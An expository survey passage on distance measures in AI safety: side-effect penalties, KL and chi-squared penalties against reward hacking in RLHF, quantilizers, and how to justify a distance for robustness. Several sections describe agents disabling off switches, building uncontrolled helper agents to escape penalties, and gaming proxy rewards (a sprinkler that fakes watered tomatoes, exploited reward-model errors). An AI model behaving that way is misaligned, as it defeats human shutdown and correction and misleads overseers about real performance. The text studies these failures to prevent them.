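Unreachability and relative reachability are not symmetric. With γ = 0.99, unreachability is 1 when the vase is broken but is intact in the baseline, because the agent can't repair it. When the vase is intact but is broken in the baseline, unreachability is only 0.01, because the agent can break it in one step. Attainable utility is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it may not be a metric, since two different states can have the same value for every auxiliary reward and therefore a distance of zero.

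A side-effect penalty can count only the abilities an agent loses, on the grounds that gaining abilities destroys nothing. When doing nothing leads to shutdown, such a penalty doesn't discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is off can't reach other states or collect rewards, so disabling the switch only adds to what it can do. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well, so that people can still shut the agent down and correct it. With their γ of 0.996, an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on is worth 250 to an agent that runs forever and 0 to one that is off, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 250. Without the simulation of later steps, the penalty would be only 1, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step.

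But a symmetric measure penalizes saving a vase as much as breaking it. *Worrying about the Vase* links this problem to the agent that puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalizing gains can stop an agent from making desirable changes. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, explain that an agent could also avoid most of the penalty by building a second agent that it doesn't control. The measure counts only the first agent's abilities, so the second agent's power adds little to the penalty.

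The next table gives Krakovna and colleagues' results for the baseline that assumes the agent had done nothing since the start. They trained simple agents in four small grid worlds, with 20 runs for each combination of choices. In the box world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner it can't be moved out of. The reachability rows use γ = 1, and the attainable utility rows use γ = 0.99.

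| Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability, losses only | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, gains and losses | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | pass | sometimes | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, gains and losses | pass | fail | pass | pass |

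With this baseline, no measure passes all four tests. Counting gains fixes the off-switch test and spoils the vase test.

For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues picked the weight β that did best on a hidden score of correct behaviour. A pass therefore shows only that a suitable weight exists, and a designer who didn't already know the correct behaviour might not find it.

Turner and colleagues changed one choice at a time in five similar worlds. Their full method, which compares each action with inaction at that step and penalizes gains as well as losses, passed all five tests. It failed only the off-switch test when it penalized only losses, and only the vase test when its baseline was inaction since the start. Relative reachability failed both tests, but the version tested used that same baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass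 all five with their two choices, so the tests provide a lot of evidence about baselines and penalizing gains, but very little about whether to count states or rewards.

### One room described as nine

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so its penalty depends on how the designer divides the world into states. For example, suppose a robot works in a building with ten rooms, each of which counts as one state. Action A permanently locks two of the rooms, and action B permanently locks a different one. With γ = 1, the penalty is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B.

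Now suppose the designer uses a more detailed map that divides B's room into nine squares. Of the 18 states, A makes 2 unreachable and B makes 9. The penalties are 2/18 for A and 9/18 for B, so B's is now much larger, although the building and the locks are the same.

Random auxiliary rewards don't avoid this. Turner and colleagues gave each state in their grid worlds a random reward between 0 and 1. If a position's value is the highest reward the robot can reach from it, that value averages m/(m + 1) when m states are reachable. The attainable utility rows below use this average.

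| Measure | Map | Charge for A | Charge for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 10 states | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Relative reachability | 18 states | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Attainable utility, random rewards | 10 states | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| Attainable utility, random rewards | 18 states | 0.006 | 0.047 |

Counting states also penalizes each broken vase half as much as the one before. If a room has 100 vases and a state records which of them are intact, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states. Breaking the first vase makes half of them unreachable and adds 0.5 to the penalty, and breaking the second adds 0.25. After the first ten, the other ninety add less than 0.001 in total, which is almost the problem that relative reachability was meant to fix. If the designer instead uses 100 auxiliary rewards, one for each vase being intact, each broken vase adds 0.01.

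The future-task method that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 clarifies what the weights mean. The agent gets a bonus for remaining able to complete a later task, which is to reach a randomly chosen goal state. If the goal is n steps from the agent's state and n′ steps from the baseline state, the bonus is proportional to γ^max(n, n′), so the agent gains nothing by being closer to the goal than the baseline is. In deterministic worlds the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and it has the same problem with the map.

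However, the weight 1/|S| is now the probability that people will next want the agent to reach that state. Dividing one room into nine squares means assuming that the next task is nine times as likely to be in that room as in any other. A designer can check that assumption against people's plans.

### Larger experiments

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so it is practical only in tiny worlds. The exact future-task method ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes. With a neural-network approximation, the agent caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 without a penalty.

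Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility in SafeLife, a much larger test environment that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the world contains fragile green patterns that do not affect the reward.

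The environment had billions of states, so generating random rewards for each one was infeasible. Instead, the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Training took five million steps on most tasks, usually with four sets of eight worlds and five runs per set.

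The next table compares the method with the same learning algorithm run without a penalty. The last column describes a simpler penalty, roughly the ℓ1 distance between the current state and the starting state.

| Task | Side effects, attainable utility | Task reward, attainable utility | ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 28% of unpenalized | higher | few side effects, less reward |
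| Remove cells | about 75% | similar | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells, with random new cells | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The ℓ1 penalty prevents more damage than the attainable utility penalty on two of the three tasks in which the world stays still. This is partly because the experiment measures damage as the Wasserstein distance between the green cells at the end and the green cells as they would have been without the agent. When nothing else moves, ℓ1 distance from the starting state closely tracks that measure. On the last task, new cells keep appearing, so the starting state is a bad baseline, and the agent wanders erratically.

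The choice of auxiliary reward also mattered. Replacing the learned number with a random combination of pixel values gave no improvement over the unpenalized agent on the removal task, but cut side effects by 48% on the last task. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because extra rewards had helped in the small worlds. A large enough penalty weight made the agent stop moving.

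### Later methods

*All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) returns to penalizing distances between states, but calculates the penalty differently. At each step, the penalty is γ times the agent's new distance from the baseline, minus its old distance. Over a whole episode these penalties cancel, except for the final distance, so an agent that breaks a vase and replaces it before the end receives no net penalty for the vase. The method prevented side effects in a range of grid worlds.

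*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) treats the problem as a game in which a human reveals the true objective only after the agent has begun to act. Until then, the agent does as well as it can on average over a range of plausible objectives, each weighted by the probability that it is what the human will turn out to want. The future-task method also uses probabilities as weights.

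*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) penalizes the distance between two agents' action probabilities instead of the distance between states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which addresses language model agents, keeps the sum of absolute differences from a cautious default action but replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from a group of overseers. It also adjusts the penalty's weight during use.

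*Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* argues that a method should state which side effects it prevents, and in what settings, before the agent acts in the real world. The theorems about these penalties guarantee much less. For example, Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world, their future-task bonus gives the agent no reason to interfere with events like the sushi dinner.

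### Whether impact can be measured without human values

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a general definition of low impact that would make a powerful AI safe even if its goal were only to make paperclips. Nobody would then have to spell out everything the AI must not harm. The Alignment Forum's entry *low impact* expresses a similar hope that low impact has a much simpler core than "avoid bad impacts".

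One proposal describes the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI should leave every combination of values about as likely as if it had never been on. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any single combination, which is an ℓ∞ norm.

Armstrong and Levinstein offer this norm only as an example, and it is a poor choice. Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to go either way, and the AI forces 50 of them to be "yes". No combination's probability changes by more than 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, even though the total variation distance between the two futures is almost 1. They reject the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it would be infinite here, and say it isn't obvious which divergence to use instead.

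Choosing which facts to measure is as hard as choosing the norm. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that discovers its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass moved, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that the concept of low impact should derive from values.

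Lindner and colleagues make the same point with a chemical plant run by an AI that is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI will choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing β doesn't help, because a high value makes the AI shut the plant down and a low one lets it release the toxic waste. A value-difference measure can distinguish the two kinds of waste, but only if someone chooses sources of value that toxic waste would affect.

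Armstrong and Levinstein partly concede this. They say designers must choose the facts carefully, and another of their proposals compares futures using utility functions meant to include everything humans may care about.

The best evidence for a value-free measure is that random auxiliary rewards worked, and in one of the small worlds five were enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting some of them also protects the one people care about. This may well be true of large-scale destruction, which interferes with almost any goal. But the rewards are random only relative to some description of the world, and in the ten-room example, changing the description can reverse which of two actions gets the larger penalty.

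Measuring impact may still require much less information about values than fully specifying what is good. Naiff and Goel argue that an agent can safely overestimate its impact, though this makes it somewhat less useful, and that people agree more about what is impactful than about what is desirable. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful. Where people disagree about impact, a designer could use the highest estimate.

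This works best while the agent can stay close to the baseline. *Low impact versus low side effects* warns that when it can't, the agent will trade off different ways of being far from the baseline, perhaps not as people would. Its behavior then depends on the relative weights of those differences. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an agent could learn weights for states from human feedback. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that an impact measure learned this way could also make the agent's reward function easier to interpret.

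## Penalties on departure from a reference policy

The penalties in the last section compare states of the world. Developers of language models usually compare behaviour instead, and penalize a model for drifting from the answers an earlier version would give.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit a reward model that predicts these choices. They then train the language model, which is now the policy π, to maximize

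E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, β is the weight of the penalty, and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before this stage. KL averages log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's answers. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) uses the same objective for tasks with checkable answers, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

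A reward model always has errors, because the data are limited and people's judgements are biased. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the main purpose of the KL penalty as limiting the damage from these errors. The reward model is expected to be most accurate on answers like those it was trained on, so the policy should stay near them. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that true quality starts to fall if the KL divergence grows too large.

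The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.05 and the reward model wrongly gives a score of 1 to an answer with a reference probability of one in a million, and 0 to everything else. Since exp(20) is about 485 million, the best policy gives that answer 99.8% of the time. Its penalty is about 0.69, which is less than its reward of almost 1.

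### A one-in-a-million action

Now suppose that a harmful action has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy and 1% under the new one, and that all other probabilities shrink in proportion. Three measures of the change are:

- KL divergence: 0.01 · ln(10,000) + 0.99 · ln(0.99), or about 0.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms)
- chi-squared divergence: 0.01²/10⁻⁶ + 0.99² − 1, or about 100
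- largest probability ratio: 0.01/10⁻⁶, or 10,000

If the action does harm C and all others are harmless, expected harm rises from C/1,000,000 to C/100.

Limiting the probability ratio bounds this harm most directly. If no action becomes more than k times as likely, expected harm is at most k times what it was under the reference policy. Using this bound doesn't require knowing C, or even which actions are harmful, but it does require grounds for thinking that the reference policy's expected harm is low.

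The earlier variance bound for chi-squared balls also applies with harm as the loss. It limits the rise in expected harm to √(χ² · V), where V is the variance of harm under the reference policy. In the example, V is about C²/1,000,000, so the bound is 10 × C/1,000, or C/100, which is the actual rise.

A KL limit also caps how likely a rare action can become, but the cap barely falls as the action gets rarer under the reference policy. The table gives the highest probability an action can reach under each limit.

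| Reference probability | KL at most 0.082 | Chi-squared at most 100 | Ratio at most 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.57% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.39% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |

Suppose a second action is a thousand times rarer than the first but does a thousand times as much harm, so its expected harm under the reference policy is the same. The highest possible expected harm under the new policy is also the same with the ratio limit, but it is about 32 times as high with the chi-squared limit and over 500 times as high with the KL limit. A KL limit therefore gives a useful bound only if harm has a known maximum, or if severe harms are extremely rare under the reference policy.

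### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits the probability ratio directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system that maximizes its stock-market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by measured utility and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With q = 1%, an action that the reference policy takes with probability one in a million has a probability of at most one in 10,000 under the quantilizer.

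The next table compares this quantilizer with the policy in the last example.

| Policy | KL | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare action raised to 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 4.6 | 99 | 100 |

The quantilizer is 56 times as far from the reference policy as the policy that takes the harmful action 1% of the time, if distance is measured by KL divergence. It is 100 times closer if distance is measured by the largest ratio of an action's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. A developer who allows at most 1 nat of KL divergence would reject the quantilizer and accept the other policy.

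The quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe its reference policy is, and it weakens over a series of choices. If the agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 1%, a sequence of actions can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Quantilizing once over whole plans avoids this, but the agent then has to sample and rank those plans.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

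Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the real value of an answer and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, a policy can have both an arbitrarily high average measured reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, and that no choice of β prevents this.

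The proof raises the probability of a reward above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward. For example, if the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy and c = 10, the new probability is 10/t.

| Threshold t | Old probability | New probability | Rise in average reward | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
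| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

The same gain requires less and less KL divergence as the threshold rises. A limit on chi-squared divergence would prevent this, because the reward in the example has a variance of 0.75. By the variance bound, a gain of 15 then requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, whatever the threshold.

If V is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference policy's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. All of the gain then comes from the error, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". The theorem doesn't assume that X and V are independent. For language models, it requires that the reward depends only on the finished text and that each chosen token is added to the text. Both conditions hold in ordinary RLHF.

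The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would grow during training, which might let real value grow too. The result doesn't hold if the reward is bounded, but clipping rewards can cause other problems. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

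One study examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences. The larger model's scores for random sequences were harder to classify. The study also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. This is fairly good evidence that the two models' errors are light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

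Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of real value, and V is unbounded, lowering β raises real value without limit. The argument seems to need tails thinner than any exponential, such as those of a normal distribution, because with an exponential tail the objective has no maximum once β is small enough. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that the errors are independent. In one example, the error averages zero at every level of real value but varies only for mediocre answers. Selecting for very high measured reward then favours mediocre answers with large positive errors over excellent ones. They suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

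Changing the divergence doesn't remove the problem entirely. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If X and V are independent and X has a much heavier tail, the average real value falls back to the reference policy's as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q therefore gains almost no real value over the reference policy, although its bound on harm still holds.

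### Comparing the states a policy visits

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for replacing KL with chi-squared in the usual penalty, and for comparing how often each policy visits each state-action pair instead of the policies' action probabilities in each state.

They assume that the measured reward has a correlation of r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If the new policy visits only combinations that the reference policy sometimes visits, then

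true gain ≥ (1/r) · (measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where each gain is over the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. With r = 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. With a chi-squared divergence of 100, as in the one-in-a-million example, the measured gain would have to exceed 6 before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

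*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) works out the worst true reward that has the given correlation. This gives a tighter bound, which raises the guaranteed gain in the first case from 0.5 to 0.8 but still guarantees nothing when the divergence is much larger. The paper reports that its method achieved better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments.

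Small changes in action probabilities can add up to large changes in the states a policy visits. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance per step of permanently leaving a good state, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their action probabilities in that state is only 0.004, but after 100 steps the new policy has a 13% chance of still being there, compared with 37% for the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty based on an f-divergence between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward in every environment.

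They tested the penalties in five environments:

- In traffic control, the measured reward is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. Without a penalty, the controlled cars block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic moves faster.
- In pandemic control, the measured reward leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose control, the measured reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
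- For a chatbot, a small reward model gives the measured reward and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- In a grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler that makes them all look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

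| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy itself | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
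| Chi-squared, states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

What the penalty compares usually matters more than which divergence it uses. In glucose control, penalties on visited states and actions improve on the reference policy by about a third with either KL or chi-squared, while penalties on action probabilities do not improve on it with either. Replacing KL with chi-squared makes a large difference only in the tomato world. In pandemic control, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on visited states alone.

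The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that receives one prompt and gives one answer, so two cells are empty. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. The chatbot's gain from chi-squared is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with KL, which was 0.27.

### Chi-squared penalties in preference training

A developer can also train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has a KL penalty built into its formula. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) add a chi-squared penalty to the KL one by replacing log(π/π_ref) in that formula with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref).

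If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. With the combined penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β times. In the earlier example, the best KL policy gave a wrongly scored answer 99.8% of the time. The combined penalty limits that answer's probability to about 18 in a million.

Huang and colleagues choose chi-squared because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. If the root-mean-square error is e on the reference policy's answers, the average error on the new policy's answers is at most e · √(1 + χ²), or about 10e when the divergence χ² is 100. They use this bound to prove that, with enough preference data, their method does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well.

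They tested both methods on summarization with a one-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Combined penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

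Long training and a low β do much less harm under the combined penalty. This is partly because the combined penalty is stronger, so the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference. In the standard setting, with β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is not significant.

### The case for KL

That result supports the common defence of KL that a sensible β and early stopping are enough. DPO's win rate peaked after about half a pass and then fell, so a developer who stopped there would have lost little. But the developer has to measure true quality, or something close to it, to know when to stop.

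KL is also adequate if reward errors are light-tailed and roughly independent of real value. If measured rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.08 from it can raise the average measured reward by at most 0.4 standard deviations.

KL's most practical advantage over chi-squared is that it is easier to estimate. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that nobody can compute KL exactly for a language model, because there are too many possible texts, so developers estimate it from samples. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so a few extreme answers can dominate the chi-squared estimate. If the log-ratio follows a bell curve over the new policy's answers and the KL divergence is 10 nats, about 20 samples are enough to estimate KL to within roughly 10%. Estimating chi-squared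 to the same accuracy takes about 50 billion.

Some methods avoid this estimate. Huang and colleagues' method needs only the probabilities of the answers in its preference data. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the states one policy visits from those the other visits, which adds another learned component that may be wrong.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on language models mostly concerns tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. When the reward is 0 or 1, it can't have a heavy tail, so Kwa and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, though a policy may still exploit a faulty checker. Some developers omit the KL penalty for certain tasks. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it for tasks with checkable answers but not in its main results on other tasks.

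*A Comedy of Estimators* reports that the choice of KL estimator, the penalty weight, and whether the penalty is applied in the reward or the loss can all affect training stability and generalization. Two teams that both use a KL penalty may therefore get different results.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of divergence matters. Li and colleagues trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries. Models trained with the usual KL penalty, or with none, got better at solving a problem in one attempt but often worse at solving it in several. These models could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. Li and colleagues also tried the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which penalizes a model for dropping answers that the reference policy gives, and the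 Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric divergence based on KL. Both improved results for single and repeated attempts.

The comparison changes more than the divergence, because the method also limits the penalty to problems that the model already solves reliably. The comparison measures lost variety rather than exploitation of a faulty reward. Forward KL penalizes a rare harmful action even less than the usual KL does. It is about 0.01 in the one-in-a-million example, and would still be about 0.01 if the action's reference probability were one in a trillion.

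## How to justify a choice of distance

The common defence that a distance puts similar things close together is empty unless someone states in what respects the things are similar and how much each respect counts.

### Why resemblance is not enough

Suppose we measure how much two things resemble each other by counting the properties they share. Take a world with only two ducklings, A and B, and a young swan, C. If every class of things counts as a property, there are seven properties that at least one of them has: {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. The two ducklings share {A, B} and {A, B, C}. Duckling A and the swan share {A, C} and {A, B, C}. Every pair shares two properties, so the swan resembles a duckling as much as the ducklings resemble each other.

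Satosi Watanabe proved a general version of this in 1969 and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling. In a world of n things, any two things share exactly 2^(n−2) classes. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, shows that the conclusion also assumes that all properties count equally. Blumson rejects that assumption and weights properties by how natural or important they are.

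The ugly duckling theorem therefore rules out getting a distance just by counting properties. Distances such as ℓ0 avoid this because they count only some properties. ℓ0 counts each pixel value once and ignores combinations of pixels. But an image can also be described by the strengths of its spatial frequencies. Brightening a 28×28 grey image evenly changes all 784 pixel values but only one frequency, so the ℓ0 distance is the largest possible when measured on pixels and the smallest nonzero distance when measured on frequencies. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups the ugly duckling with "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Both puzzles depend on which descriptions a language treats as basic.

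Goodman's essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) argues that which things are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. At an airport, for example, a spectator may compare luggage by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination.

Fixing a task removes Watanabe's problem, because most properties are then irrelevant, but it removes only part of Goodman's. If the pilot cares only about weight, the distance between two bags is the difference in their weights, and only the unit remains to be chosen. Someone loading the hold cares about both weight and volume, and has to decide how many litres count as much as one kilogram. The hold's limits can settle this. If it can take at most 2,000 kilograms and 10,000 litres, one kilogram uses the same share of the weight limit as five litres use of the volume limit. A justification for a distance has to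 include both which properties matter and how to weigh them against each other.

Human judgements can supply both, as they did for DreamSim, though they aren't always symmetric, as a metric must be. In experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky, people typically judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

### What an attacker can do

When the danger is an attacker, the exchange rate can come from what each change costs that attacker. Gilmer and colleagues want security research to start from this, and they sort attackers by what their input has to achieve:

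- It must be indistinguishable from an input that somebody else chose.
- It must keep the content of a given input. For example, someone who posts a private photograph to humiliate a person needs that person to stay recognizable.
- It must not look or sound suspicious, like a television advertisement that secretly gives orders to a voice assistant.
- It must deliver something, such as a sales message or working malware.
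- It can be anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

A small ℓp ball comes closest to requiring that an altered input be indistinguishable from the original, but Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case of that requirement. Spam is a better case for using a distance. They praise earlier work on a filter that resists deliberate misspellings, because spammers were already misspelling words to avoid filters. Counting altered characters makes sense there, since each one makes the advertisement harder to read and so less effective.

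The easiest attack may not be small under any distance the defender considered. Researchers often justify studying small changes with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker can knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works every time. They also attacked the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, leaving the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle was almost as easy, causing an error after a median of six attempts.

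Attackers can also choose which image to start from. If a classifier gets 5% of ordinary images wrong, an attacker can submit ordinary images until one fails, with a change of size zero. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack easier, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of attacker is. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks was better than an undefended one only if ℓ∞ attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Someone who justifies a distance by how hard each change is for an attacker therefore needs evidence about how often that attacker appears, and has to update it as attackers adapt. The argument that ℓp robustness is a minimum requirement doesn't depend on such evidence, but it is mainly a reason to run tests.

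### Sensors and operating conditions

In many systems, errors come from imperfect instruments and changing surroundings rather than from an attacker. Engineers can then take the distance from the instruments' specifications. Suppose a controller reads temperature to within 0.5 °C and pressure to within 2 hectopascals. Dividing each error by its tolerance makes the set of possible errors an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. The specifications thus determine the norm, the radius, and how many hectopascals count as much as one degree.

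Standards and regulators follow a similar approach. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers formal methods for assessing neural networks. One property it describes is stability, meaning that the output stays the same while the input varies over a stated domain. In the second version of its machine learning guidance, issued in March 2024, the European aviation regulator EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model has to work, called its operational design domain, and to verify that the trained model is stable across all of them.

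For a system that recognizes runways, such a domain might list the angle of approach, the distance to the runway, the time of day and the weather. A range of approach angles is easier to check against the real world than an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. It also covers changes that are large in pixel distance, since a slightly different angle moves the runway's edge across the image.

But physical facts often don't determine the shape of the ball. Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to each of an image's 3,072 values. An ℓ2 ball of radius about 0.22 contains the noise in 99% of pictures, and so does an ℓ∞ ball of radius about 4.7/255. But the ℓ∞ ball also contains changes with an ℓ2 size of about 1.0, which this camera would practically never produce, so a designer who picks it has to prove far more than the camera's noise requires. If noise is the only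 concern, the designer can estimate the model's failure rate directly by testing it on noisy images, without choosing a ball.

A specification also covers only the conditions that somebody listed. For example, a cracked lens can change an image in ways that no tolerance for noise or brightness covers.

### Invariances and axioms

Sometimes a mathematician can list conditions that any reasonable distance should meet and prove that only one distance meets them. The best-known result of this kind concerns small changes to a probability distribution. Nikolai Chentsov proved in 1972 that, for distributions over finitely many outcomes, only one Riemannian metric survives a natural requirement, apart from a constant factor. A Riemannian metric measures small changes with an inner product, so lengths and angles behave locally as they do in ordinary geometry. The one that survives is the Fisher metric,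 which gives a small change dp the squared length

Σᵢ dpᵢ² / pᵢ.

Irrelevant detail should not affect the distance. Suppose we record each outcome together with the toss of an unrelated fair coin. An outcome with probability pᵢ and change dpᵢ then becomes two, each with probability pᵢ/2 and change dpᵢ/2. The Fisher length stays the same, because the two contribute 2 · (dpᵢ/2)² / (pᵢ/2) = dpᵢ²/pᵢ to its square, as the original outcome did. The squared ℓ2 length is halved, so it has the same fault as the side-effect penalty that depended on how many squares a map divides a room into.

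Chentsov's theorem is a weaker reason to choose the Fisher metric than it seems. Total variation is also unaffected by the coin, and the theorem excludes it only because it doesn't come from an inner product. The KL and chi-squared divergences are unaffected by the coin too, and for small changes both are proportional to the squared Fisher length. They differ for large changes, such as the rise in the harmful action's probability from one in a million to 1%. Under the Fisher metric, the shortest path between those two distributions has a length of about 0.20, out of a maximum of π. A developer who chose the Fisher metric for its uniqueness would therefore treat this change as small, as would a developer who used KL.

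Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, apply axioms to a more practical problem. A vision foundation model turns an image into an embedding of length 1, which other systems then use. They wanted to measure how much the embedding varies when people compress, blur or brighten the image, and they asked for five properties:

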